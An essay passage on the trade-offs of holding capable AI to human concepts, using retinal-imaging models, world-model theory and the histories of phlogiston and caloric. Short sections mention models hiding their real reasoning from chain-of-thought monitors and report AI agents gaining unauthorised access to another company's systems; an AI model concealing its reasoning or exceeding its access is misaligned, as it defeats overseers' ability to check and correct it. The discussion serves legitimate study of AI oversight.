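# What It Costs to Hold a Capable AI to Human Concepts

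## What does it mean to hold an AI to human concepts?

People who rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system often require it to predict, report or reason in concepts they already have, so that they can check its work. This requirement is a concept constraint. It hinders the system little while the system and its users use the same concepts, but it can hinder the system a good deal once it predicts from something its users have no concept for.

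In eye medicine, for example, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks (programs that learn a task by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples) on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Among other things, the networks learned to tell a patient's sex. Given randomly chosen photographs of one man and one woman, they can tell which is which about 97 times in 100. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a similar result from 84,743 photographs, and notes that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

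The finding captivated many ophthalmologists, according to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), and some set out to find features that a person could use. Poplin and colleagues had made heat maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that most influence a prediction. For predictions of sex, the maps mostly marked the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they didn't show what differs there. They also came from separate, weaker networks that the team trained only to draw them. The later model's results suggest that a different area matters, the fovea, which is the spot of sharpest vision. The model was correct for 69.4% of eyes with disease there, compared with 85.4% of healthy eyes.

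Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, predict sex with a statistical formula fitted only to 42 quantities that an eye doctor can name and measure, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine spots. Anyone in the field can understand the findings: women's optic discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the fovea, and the tissue around the disc is greener. The formula gets the sex right for 80.4% of people over forty. Yamashita and colleagues compare this with 97% for the network and conclude that their 42 quantities may not capture all of the difference between the sexes.

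They are probably right, though the gap is smaller than it looks. The network's 0.97 is a ranking score, which runs higher than the share of correct answers. The later model scored 0.93 but gave correct answers 86.5% of the time, and that share fell to 78.6% on photographs from another hospital. The formula also learned from only 1,653 eyes.

Guessing a patient's sex has few consequences, but Poplin and colleagues also predicted who would have a major cardiovascular event within five years. Using only the photograph, they did about as well as a standard European risk calculator (0.70 against 0.72, both with wide margins of error). A doctor has to act on that prediction before anyone can check it, and may reasonably want it put in terms of blood pressure and arteries.

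### Concepts, world models and ontologies

Here, a concept is a reusable unit of knowledge for sorting cases and making predictions, whether or not there is a word for it. "Optic disc" is a concept, and so is whatever general pattern lets the network sort eyes by sex.

A world model is the internal structure from which a person or an AI system predicts what will happen. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a compact representation of an environment that lets a system predict how the environment will change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a stricter test and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner, whose network takes in camera images and drives the motors. A floor plan is the network's world model if the activity in the middle of the network encodes the robot's position on the plan, and that position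 is enough to determine where the robot goes next.

Let W be the world, α the process that turns the world into input, and f₁ the first part of the network, which turns input into internal activity. The network contains a world model M if there is a function g that reads M off the activity, and a function φ that simplifies the world into M, such that φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Reading the position off the network then gives the same answer as marking it on the plan by hand. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate g could "find" almost anything in almost any network. Accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a program has a world model. A program that looks up every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table predicts the next board perfectly, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game.

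Because φ must be simple but nobody can write down the real world as a mathematical object, Li and colleagues suggest counting a φ as simple if a person can describe it in terms they reasonably understand. As a side effect, researchers who follow this suggestion can detect only world models made of human concepts.

An ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a world model is built from. The floor plan's ontology includes walls, furniture and positions, but not air currents. An ontology mismatch occurs when terms in one ontology have no simple counterpart in another. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) depicts human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, each containing concepts the other lacks. Its example from the machine's side is the 37th move played by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion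 Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have been based on a general pattern that no player had thought of and that people have yet to work out.

The same word can also refer to different concepts in people and machines. Researchers found a single unit in a network trained on product reviews whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and they called it the sentiment neuron. Li and colleagues count it as a small world model of the writer's state of mind. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, because it overlaps with human sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways. They assume, without proving it, that most concepts that people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on close inspection.

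### Three places to apply the constraint

People can build human concepts into a model so that it must compute its answer from them. Yamashita and colleagues' formula uses 42 named quantities, and nothing else about the photograph can affect the result. A concept bottleneck model does the same with a neural network, which first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification* lists concept-based models as one way to give clinicians a risk prediction whose basis they can interpret.

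Under a looser demand, the system may compute as it likes but must answer questions put in human terms. The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, from the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses the question "Is there a cat in the room?" An idealised person takes in an observation ω, works out how probable each possible state s of the room is, and puts the result into words, for instance that the cat probably left a moment ago. The post writes this as HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)), where q is the question and O(s) is what the person would observe in state s. The rule Answer works on probabilities over the person's states. An AI with a different world model has probabilities over different states, so the rule can't be applied to them until someone supplies a translation.

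Holding an AI to human concepts can also mean requiring it to reason in language people can read. A language model can compute only so much in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to writing out the working for a mathematics problem. Hashim reports that OpenAI caught misaligned behaviour in a model during its training by monitoring the model's written reasoning.

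Heat maps are weaker than any of these. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* distinguishes models whose design allows direct inspection from explanations that approximate a finished model's reasoning. A heat map is one of those explanations, and it does not limit which concepts the model can use.

### Blocked knowledge and hidden reasoning

Holding a model to human concepts may block knowledge, by preventing the model from using or expressing what it has learned. A constraint inside the model limits what it can use. For example, Yamashita and colleagues' formula cannot use anything in the eye photographs beyond the 42 quantities. If the constraint applies only to the model's reports, the model can still use what it has learned but may be unable to express it. AlphaGo could play its 37th move, but an explanation limited to patterns Go players already knew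 might have had to leave out the move's purpose.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, argue that requiring an algorithm to be understandable can lower the best possible performance but never raise it. The algorithms people can understand are a subset of all the algorithms that could do a task, so the best of them can equal the best overall but never beat it. This is true, but it doesn't tell us the size of the loss, which may be zero. It also concerns the best algorithm that exists, while training finds one good algorithm among many. The argument can therefore be correct alongside the opposing view, which Blackman and Veerapen report from the computer scientist Rudin and others, that flexible models often fit quirks of their training data and that a model built around what experts know can perform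 better in a new hospital.

The other drawback is hidden reasoning, where the system presents human concepts but uses different ones to reach its answer. The heat maps for the eye photographs are a mild and openly declared example, since one network made the predictions and another made the maps. The risk is more serious with written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the chance to read a model's reasoning promising but possibly fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect indicators that models will become harder to monitor this way as developers scale them up.

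Blocked knowledge is easier to notice than hidden reasoning. It lowers the system's score, which anyone can see if they have an unconstrained model for comparison, whereas hidden reasoning may not lower the score at all. So when a constrained system performs as well as an unconstrained one, the human concepts may have been sufficient, or the system may have found a way around them.

### Why people want the constraint

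The simplest reason to require an AI to use human concepts is that people can then check its reasoning. One model, trained on hospital records, rated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the records did do better, because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. A doctor can spot the problem immediately if told that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, but not from a risk score alone. London, the most prominent critic of such requirements in the literature that Blackman and Veerapen review, replies that the model had correctly learned the risk under the usual care, and that with data on treatments even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is without that care. This is a fair defence of the model, but someone still has to notice that the treatment data are missing, and readable terms help with that.

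Checking a model's predictions is useful because people can then correct its mistakes. A clinician who understands the basis for a prediction can overrule it, and a developer can repair the model. But an explanation in familiar words doesn't guarantee that the reader will catch a mistake. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians have difficulty telling accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and that the inaccurate ones can mislead them.

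Accountability is a separate matter because it concerns people who had no part in running the system. A patient who loses a place in a queue for treatment may want to appeal, which requires a stated reason they can contest. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) extend this concern to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. They argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of scrutiny. They were writing after a summer in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

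People also want to take part in decisions. A patient choosing a treatment weighs its risks against what matters to them, and some ethicists argue that this requires a conversation about reasons, which a score alone cannot provide. Opponents answer that medicine has never met this standard. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully knowing how either works, and consent has never required patients to understand a treatment's mechanism, only its risks and benefits.

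Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus. They think a clinician may properly use an opaque tool if careful trials have established its accuracy. But they assume the clinician has other evidence and makes the decision, and they find the case against opaque systems that decide alone compelling. Much current AI is moving away from the situation they assume, and people need a better explanation from a system when they do less alongside it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concerns agents that work unsupervised on open-ended tasks, some of them in critical infrastructure. The institute asks that people be able to tell when such a system makes mistakes, exceeds its authority or follows a strategy nobody approved.

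### Concepts before values

Another argument for shared concepts comes from research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system cannot learn what people value until it has the concepts people act on. For example, if someone stands in a bicycle lane because they don't know what one is, an observer who assumes they do know must conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

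The formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. The standard method looks for the reward R that best explains a person's path ζ through an environment, using P(R | ζ), and assumes that the person knows the environment's true dynamics, T. Rane and colleagues infer both the reward and the person's own simplified picture of those dynamics, T̃, using P(R, T̃ | ζ). They then bound how much worse a learner can do on the true task by ignoring T̃. The gap is at most γ·Rmax/(1−γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃, where Rmax is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future rewards. The factor γ/(1−γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so for a far-sighted agent even a slight misreading of someone's concepts could in the worst case do great damage.

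To test whether the damage occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues built mazes with two goals and some shortcuts that are easy to overlook. In the hard case, the walker prefers one goal but does not know about the shortcuts, and so reaches it in only one maze of three. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal. The joint method inferred the correct preference, as did 70 of 100 human participants. Participants scored 98 or 99% in the three easier cases. The researchers acknowledge that the environment was a toy. The program had to consider only two possible pictures of the maze, both of which they had written by hand.

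The result supports the conclusion that an AI should know human concepts, but not that it should think only in them. The successful program represented both the walker's picture of the maze and the true one, including the shortcuts. If it had been limited to the walker's picture, it could have understood the walker but could never have pointed out a shortcut.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) go further and ask that AI systems understand the world through the same concepts that people use. They worry that people and AI systems can use the same word for different concepts, as when an image classifier learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. They give the example of a young child and an adult dividing juice between a tall glass and a wide one. The child has no concept of volume and thinks the tall glass holds more, so the two will struggle to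 agree on a fair share however much both care about fairness. But the adult has the better concept in this example, and nobody would resolve the disagreement by holding the adult to the child's. Rane, Bruna and colleagues accept that unfamiliar thinking like AlphaGo's may be highly desirable when the aim is discovery, but they want it kept out of settings such as driving, where people must be able to anticipate what a machine will do.

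### Why the history of science bears on this

*Concept Alignment* also points to evidence from the history of science. Scientists have repeatedly had two sets of concepts that overlap without matching. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian both spoke of "motion", but the Aristotelian meant changes of quality in general and the Newtonian meant the paths of moving bodies, and neither could judge the other's claims by their own standards. Old words survive such changes but take on new meanings. "Atom" once meant indivisible, and "planet" meant wanderer.

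These episodes are useful to anyone weighing a concept constraint because we can examine both ontologies, which we cannot do with present-day AI. The older scientists and their successors left their predictions and arguments in writing. A historian can therefore ask what was right about the old concepts, which of the old claims carry over into the new terms, and what science would have lost under a rule against abandoning those concepts. Examples include phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies released, as well as caloric, mass and species.

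The comparison has two weaknesses. First, historians mostly study the changes that succeeded, so the record may be biased towards new concepts. A chemist in 1780 had to choose between old and new concepts without knowing which would succeed. Second, the people who introduced the new concepts could explain them. They wrote textbooks, answered critics and trained students in a language they shared with their opponents. A neural network that classifies eyes by sex does none of this, so its users have to extract the concept themselves, if there is one.

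## What was lost and kept when chemists gave up phlogiston?

For much of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning with phlogiston, a substance they believed combustible bodies contain and release when they burn. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl had set out the theory by 1730. By 1789, when the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier published his textbook, many chemists had accepted a rival theory that a burning body takes in oxygen from the air. Both sides worked with the same metals, flames and gases but described them in different terms.

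### How phlogiston explained burning

Chemists called phlogiston a principle. Sankey, in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, describes a principle as a basic ingredient whose presence gives a body some property, in this case the ability to burn. In the theory, burning wood releases its phlogiston into the air. Air can hold only so much phlogiston, so a candle in a sealed jar goes out once the air is full.

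Metals fitted the same pattern. When lead or mercury is heated in air for long enough, it loses its shine and becomes a powder, which chemists called a calx and now call an oxide. According to the phlogiston theory, the metal has broken down into calx and phlogiston, and the phlogiston has escaped. Heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so chemists thought it was rich in phlogiston, and that this phlogiston combined with the calx to form the metal again. The theory also explained why metals look so alike, since they were all thought to get their metallic properties from phlogiston.

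The English chemist Joseph Priestley extended the account to living things. In the longer report that Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints, he says that burning bodies and breathing animals both load the air with phlogiston until it can support neither flame nor life, and that growing plants take the phlogiston out again. Chemists still group burning, the calcination of metals and breathing together as reactions with oxygen, and smelting as the reverse. Rusting and breathing don't look related, so grouping them was a real discovery, and chemists made it with a concept they later abandoned.

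Chemists could also use phlogiston to predict new results. By 1783 Priestley thought that inflammable air (hydrogen) was phlogiston. If so, a calx heated in it should absorb the gas and turn into metal. He heated lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air with a large burning lens, and the calx did turn into lead while the gas disappeared.

### The problem of weight

A metal gains weight when it turns into calx, even though, in phlogiston theory, it has lost an ingredient. About 200.6 grams of mercury yields about 216.6 grams of calx, a gain of 8%. If only phlogiston moved, the phlogiston that left the metal must have weighed minus 16 grams. A few chemists considered negative weight, but more accepted that the metal absorbs something from the air while it gives up phlogiston. The philosopher Philip Kitcher considers this a reasonable response, though he thinks the evidence came to favour Lavoisier.

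Priestley had already collected the gas that the metal absorbs. Mercury calx is unusual because heat alone turns it back into metal, without charcoal. On 1 August 1774 Priestley heated some with a lens and collected a gas in which a candle burned with a very vigorous flame. For months he did not suspect that the gas was fit to breathe, because he had already made another gas that was noxious even though a candle could burn brightly in it. At the start of March 1775 a chemical test persuaded him that the new gas was as good as common air. A week later he shut a mouse in some of it. The same quantity of common air should have lasted the mouse a quarter of an hour, but it survived for half an hour. That month Priestley reported in *An Account of Further Discoveries in Air* that the gas was five or six times better than common air for breathing and burning.

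Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". He believed that air is fit to breathe to the extent that it can take up phlogiston from the lungs, so the best air had to contain the least phlogiston. Sankey attributes a second reason to him, that the calx had become a metal and must have got its phlogiston from somewhere, but Priestley's letter gives only the argument about breathing.

Lavoisier heard about the gas from Priestley in Paris in October 1774 and came to interpret the experiment in the opposite way. When 216.6 grams of mercury calx turns back into 200.6 grams of mercury, it gives off 16 grams of gas, exactly the weight the metal had gained. So mercury is an element, its calx is a compound of mercury and oxygen, and calcination joins two substances, whereas the older chemists thought it separated two. Charcoal removes oxygen from a calx rather than adding anything to it.

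Lavoisier applied the same reasoning to Priestley's experiment of 1783. The lead calx must have lost weight as it became metal, and the lost oxygen must have joined the inflammable air to form water, which would be hard to notice in a vessel standing over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water.

This did not end the phlogiston theory, because the English chemist Henry Cavendish had a version that accounted for the water. He had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and obtained water. In 1784 he proposed that inflammable air is water with phlogiston added and dephlogisticated air is water with phlogiston removed. When the two combine, the phlogiston passes from the first to the second, and only water remains.

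Cavendish's theory also accounts for the weights. In modern figures, 2 grams of inflammable air and 16 grams of dephlogisticated air make 18 grams of water. If the inflammable air contains m grams of phlogiston, the other 2 − m grams are water. The dephlogisticated air is what remains of 16 + m grams of water after it loses m grams of phlogiston. The water adds up to 18 grams whatever m is. Mercury turning into calx loses m grams of phlogiston and gains 16 + m grams of water, so its weight rises from 200.6 to 216.6 grams, and m cancels again. Chemists could therefore refute the simple theory, in which the metal only loses phlogiston, by weighing, but they could not refute Cavendish's that way.

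### Translating the old sentences

A chemist dealing only with the simple theory might still hope for a dictionary with one entry for "phlogiston". The statements below show what happens when someone tries to write it. Those about paint, metals, airs and explosions come from Priestley's letters of 1775. The other two are Priestley's conclusion from the lead experiment and a claim that the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele made in 1774. Chang recounts both in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*.

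| Phlogiston chemistry | Later chemistry | What "phlogiston" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The oil in paint gives phlogiston to the air and spoils it. | Oil takes oxygen from the air as it dries. | Oxygen, moving the other way |
| Most metals contain phlogiston. | Most metals can combine with oxygen. | A capacity, not an ingredient |
| The purest air contains the least phlogiston. | The air best for breathing contains the most oxygen. | A lack of oxygen |
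| Nitrous air contains the most phlogiston. | Nitric oxide readily removes oxygen from other air. | A tendency to take up oxygen |
| Lead calx absorbs phlogiston from inflammable air. | Hydrogen takes oxygen from lead oxide and forms water. | Hydrogen, but the lead does not absorb it |
| Manganese removes phlogiston from muriatic acid. | Manganese dioxide removes hydrogen from hydrochloric acid and leaves chlorine. | Hydrogen |
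| In an explosion, nitrous acid joins phlogiston to form a sulphur, which breaks up at once. | None | Nothing |

The two statements about airs come from a single sentence. Priestley ranked gases by how much phlogiston they held, from dephlogisticated air through common air and "phlogisticated air" (mostly nitrogen) to nitrous air (nitric oxide). "Lack of oxygen" works as a translation for the first three, but the last step on the scale measures something else, because nitric oxide contains oxygen and takes up more, while nitrogen contains none and takes up none. Priestley partly noticed this, adding that the phlogiston in nitrous air also seemed to be combined differently.

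The account of the explosion can't be translated because of the word "sulphur". Phlogiston chemists thought ordinary sulphur was an acid combined with phlogiston, so they could reasonably suppose that a different acid would form a different, more inflammable sulphur. Priestley was reporting this usual view and doubted part of it. If sulphur is an element, there is no such family of substances for the account to describe. We can call the account false, but we can't say in the new terms what would have made it true.

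Cavendish's improved theory is no easier to translate into modern terms. He said that dephlogisticated air (oxygen) is water without phlogiston, so "phlogiston" would have to mean hydrogen. But he also said that inflammable air (hydrogen) is water with phlogiston added. Water becomes hydrogen only by losing its oxygen, so here adding phlogiston has to mean removing oxygen.

The pattern of exchange carries over best. Phlogiston theory held that whenever one body lost phlogiston another gained it, much as chemists now say that whenever one substance is oxidized another is reduced. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues on such grounds that the phlogiston theory correctly described part of the causal structure of the world. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, likewise find substantial structural continuity between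 phlogiston and oxygen. This continuity explains how Priestley could predict that lead would appear in his vessel even though he was wrong about what was moving.

### Kuhn and Kitcher on whether translation is possible

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made failures of this kind central to his account of science. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls that he and Paul Feyerabend borrowed the word "incommensurability" from mathematics, where it describes two lengths with no common measure. They used it for their claim that when a change of theory changes the meanings of scientific terms, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

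In another essay Kuhn equates incommensurability with untranslatability. By translation he means an almost mechanical process of following a manual that lists, for each context, which words to substitute so that true sentences stay true. Historians can still understand phlogiston by learning the old vocabulary, much as they would learn a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes Kuhn's later view, in which translation fails only for small groups of terms that people define through one another. "Phlogiston", "principle", "calx" and "air" form such a group. Both sides could still freely use words outside it, such as "candle", "mouse" and "gram".

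Kitcher replied that we should consider what a term refers to each time it is used. Chemists fixed the reference of "dephlogisticated air" in more than one way. Priestley sometimes applied the phrase to the gas in a particular vessel, which was oxygen. At other times he meant whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, and the phrase then referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Kitcher at one stage proposed translating each use separately, so that a historian can credit Priestley with true statements about oxygen, such as that a candle burns brightly in it, without calling his theory true.

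Sankey objects that this isn't translation. A translator can render "bank" in French as *rive* for the side of a river and *banque* for a financial institution without losing anything, because the two meanings are unrelated. But Priestley thought that the gas in his vessel and the gas his theory described were the same. If a translator uses two different phrases for them, that belief disappears from the text, and it is the belief that Lavoisier rejected. Kuhn raised a similar objection.

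The statements in the table support Kuhn's claim about the dictionary. Kitcher's method works well for "dephlogisticated air", because there was a sample to point to. It works less well for "phlogiston", which often has to be replaced by a lack, a capacity or a movement in the opposite direction, and none of these is a thing the word could have referred to all along. Some uses are also hard to sort, because Priestley introduced the name "dephlogisticated air" in a sentence that both pointed to the gas and described it by his theory. The sorting also requires knowing about oxygen, so Priestley could not have done it himself.

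More importantly, though, Kitcher is right that people can compare theories they can't translate. Sankey agrees, arguing that if two terms refer to the same gas, chemists can ask which side describes it correctly, even if the terms differ in meaning.

How much the failure matters depends on what a translation is for. The psychologist Susan Carey argued that the two obvious ways to present a phlogiston text in modern language both fail as translations. In her view, keeping the old word and explaining it is language teaching, while substituting different modern words in different places makes the text disjointed. Edward replies in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu* that no single idea of translation supports both complaints. A disjointed text is enough if we only want to express the same propositions, and teaching one side some vocabulary is enough if we want rivals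 to be able to argue and settle their differences. The chemists did well by that second standard. Cavendish set out both theories and compared them, and Priestley could test a consequence that Lavoisier had drawn in terms Priestley rejected.

### Did chemists give up phlogiston too early?

Chang thinks that many chemists abandoned phlogiston before the evidence required it. He denies that nearly everyone converted quickly, and that they did so because Lavoisier's theory was plainly better. He lists 24 scientists who held out, stayed undecided or opposed Lavoisier on new grounds. The list is slightly too long, since it is meant to show dissent after 1789 and three of the people on it were dead by 1786. The others include Cavendish, who wrote in 1784 that phlogiston "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory.

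Some of the dissenters wanted to keep phlogiston to explain things that oxygen didn't. Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin, who found that many chemists accepted oxygen to account for weights but kept phlogiston for what we would now call energy. The Scottish geologist James Hutton described phlogiston circulating through the environment, much as modern accounts describe the cycles of carbon and energy. Giving up phlogiston was a loss, at least for a time, because the concept of oxygen explains what coal combines with when it burns but not why coal is useful as a fuel. Phlogiston was still an imperfect idea of energy, because it placed in the fuel alone something that depends on both the fuel and the oxygen.

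According to Chang, chemists who adopted Lavoisier's theory also stopped paying attention to some observations. For example, Scheele had reported that acid alone dissolved only part of the manganese, but dissolved all of it when he added something rich in phlogiston, such as sugar or honey.

The philosophers whom Chang opposes defend the switch in several ways. Kitcher points to Richard Kirwan, a prominent defender of phlogiston, who explained the extra weight of a calx by supposing that it had absorbed water or fixed air (carbon dioxide). But nobody could extract fixed air from a calx that had no carbon impurities, and Kirwan eventually gave up. Chang accepts this account of Kirwan but replies that Kitcher never examines Cavendish's theory of 1784, which did not have this problem.

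Andrew Pyle defends Lavoisier's theory as simpler because it explained burning with three factors, while the compromise theories needed four. Chang replies that the count depends on what one includes. Lavoisier also included a substance of light in his theory, and some phlogiston chemists used phlogiston itself to explain heat.

Alan Musgrave judges the two theories by their successful new predictions, which the phlogiston chemists stopped making after 1783. Chang finds few from Lavoisier's side either. Lavoisier had expected oxygen and hydrogen to form an acid and tried repeatedly to make one. He proposed that water was a compound only after Cavendish had produced it from the two gases. He could then predict that iron filings in water would rust and release hydrogen, but so could Cavendish, who thought the iron gave its phlogiston to the water.

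Lavoisier expected an acid because he thought oxygen made substances acidic, and he made its name from the Greek for "acid-former". He was wrong, since muriatic (hydrochloric) acid contains no oxygen. Cavendish pointed out that if the acidity came from oxygen, phlogiston should have been able to remove it, but could not. Lavoisier assumed that better methods would extract the oxygen, and he listed what would remain, the "muriatic radical", as an element. His followers insisted that chlorine was muriatic acid with oxygen added. Scheele's description of it as muriatic acid with phlogiston removed was much closer to the truth. Humphry Davy later persuaded chemists that chlorine is itself an element. Lavoisier's table of elements also included caloric, a supposed substance of heat.

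So Cavendish had reasonable grounds for staying with phlogiston in 1784, but chemistry would not necessarily have done better by keeping it. Chang gives the best argument that it would not have. Phlogiston did not return after Lavoisier's execution in 1794, or even after chemists rejected his theories of acids and heat. Chang attributes this to a growing view among chemists that matter was built from stable components that they could weigh, separate and recombine. Phlogiston did not fit this view because its role was to give other substances their properties. In Cavendish's theory, it could weigh anything from nothing to 2 grams for every 18 grams of water without changing any result, so it was of little use to a chemist who wanted to know what something was made of.

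Lavoisier's side also restricted other people's concepts by replacing the old chemical names with a system based on their own theory. A chemist who wrote "lead oxide" was already saying that the powder contained oxygen. The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who thought the evidence was still insufficient, was annoyed that the new names forced chemists to choose between the theories early.

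### What a reporter limited to phlogiston could say

Suppose someone who knows modern chemistry must answer questions from a chemist of 1775, using only that chemist's concepts. The reporter could answer these correctly:

- Will a candle go out sooner in a small sealed jar or a large one? In the small one, because less air can absorb less phlogiston.
- Will charcoal turn lead calx back into metal? Yes, by supplying phlogiston.
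- Will a mouse live longer in common air or in the gas from mercury calx? In the gas, which contains less phlogiston.
- What will happen to lead calx heated in inflammable air? It will become lead, and the gas will disappear.

All of these are about what will happen. The explanations are wrong, but a chemist who relied on them would make the right prediction. Other questions cause more trouble:

- How much weight will a metal gain when it becomes a calx? The reporter can give the figure, because grams belong to both vocabularies, but can't explain it. The chemist would have to take it on trust and ask again for the next metal. Cavendish's concepts of 1784 would allow an explanation, in terms of water that the calx does not contain.
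- What is water made of? The chemist believes that water is an element, and has no terms for its parts.
- What do water, mercury calx and common air have in common? They all contain oxygen, for which the chemist's only name means air that has lost its phlogiston.
- How much phlogiston is there in a pound of lead? The true answer is "none", but the chemist would take this to mean that lead can't turn into a calx, which is false. If the reporter says "plenty", the chemist will correctly predict what happens when someone heats the lead, and will go on believing in something that isn't there.

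## How could the caloric theory of heat give right answers?

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept caloric, a supposed fluid that physicists used to explain heat until about the middle of the nineteenth century. Unlike phlogiston, which chemists had used mostly for qualitative predictions, caloric was used to calculate quantities, and some of the results are still correct even though the fluid doesn't exist.

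### A fluid that nobody could create or destroy

*A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes Lavoisier's version of the theory, in which caloric is a weightless, elastic fluid that flows from warmer bodies to colder ones. Its total amount never changes, and its particles repel each other and attract the particles of ordinary matter.

The repulsion explained why things expand when they get hotter, why gases are springy and why heat spreads out. In the theory, heating an iron bar added caloric, which pushed outwards and made the bar grow. According to course notes from the LSE (London School of Economics), temperature was the density of caloric in a body.

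Because the total amount of caloric never changed, physicists could calculate how much moved from one object to another. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 60 °C with a kilogram at 20 °C, the cold water gains the caloric that the hot water loses, and the mixture settles at 40 °C. Physicists also measured the different amounts of caloric that other substances need to warm by one degree.

Melting ice seemed to make caloric disappear. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black heated a block of ice and found that neither the ice nor the water running off it got any warmer. He concluded that the caloric had combined with the particles of water in a "latent" form that a thermometer can't detect, and that it would come out again when the water froze. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much heat as warming a kilogram of water from 0 to 80 °C. So anyone who accepts latent caloric can correctly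 predict that pouring a kilogram of water at 80 °C over a kilogram of ice at 0 °C will leave two kilograms of water at 0 °C.

Votsis and Schurz call Black's mechanism ad hoc because he gave no details or independent evidence for it. But he accounted for the heat correctly, and physicists still speak of latent heat. They now think the heat breaks the bonds between the ice molecules and stays in the water as potential energy.

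In all these examples, heat passes from one body to another and does almost no mechanical work, so the total amount of heat does stay the same.

### The speed of sound

Isaac Newton calculated that sound should travel through air at v = √(p/ρ), where p is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At 0 °C and ordinary pressure this gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton knew his figure was too low, and neither he nor the mathematicians after him found an explanation that lasted.

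In 1816 the French mathematician Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, found the missing part by thinking about caloric. When heated air is free to expand, only some of the caloric it receives raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent and increases its volume. Squeezing the air back to its old volume releases the latent caloric, which warms the air. A sound wave squeezes air too quickly for this heat to escape. The squeezed air is hotter than Newton had assumed, so it pushes back harder and the sound travels faster.

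To calculate the effect, let c_v be the heat that warms a quantity of air by one degree at fixed volume, and c_p the larger amount needed when the air is free to expand. In modern notation, the heat that enters the air during a small change of pressure and volume is

δq = c_v·T·(dp/p) + c_p·T·(dV/V),

where T is the temperature measured from absolute zero. In a sound wave no heat has time to enter or leave, so δq = 0 and dp/p = −γ·(dV/V), where γ = c_p/c_v. Newton had in effect assumed that γ is 1. Air is really γ times as stiff, and the speed becomes v = √(γp/ρ). For air γ is about 1.4, and 280 times the square root of 1.4 is 331.

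The best experiments Laplace could find gave γ = 1.5. This raised the speed of sound from Newton's formula at 6 °C from 282 metres per second to 345, but members of the French Academy had measured 337. Laplace thought experimental error might account for the difference. He suggested that physicists could find γ more accurately by working backwards from the measured speed of sound. This gave him 1.4254, which is much closer to the modern value than 1.5 is.

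He was wrong about where the heat goes. Air that expands as it warms has to push back the atmosphere around it, and about two sevenths of the heat goes into this work instead of staying in the air in latent form. Compressing the air again does work on it, which warms it.

The two accounts agree as long as the air has something to push against, but they disagree about air that expands into a vacuum. If expansion makes caloric latent, the air must cool, but if air cools only because it does work, its temperature should stay the same, because a vacuum offers nothing to push against. The English physicist James Joule tested this in the 1840s and found no overall change in temperature. Laplace's mistake didn't affect his formula for the speed of sound, because sound waves don't involve a vacuum.

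### Carnot's best engine

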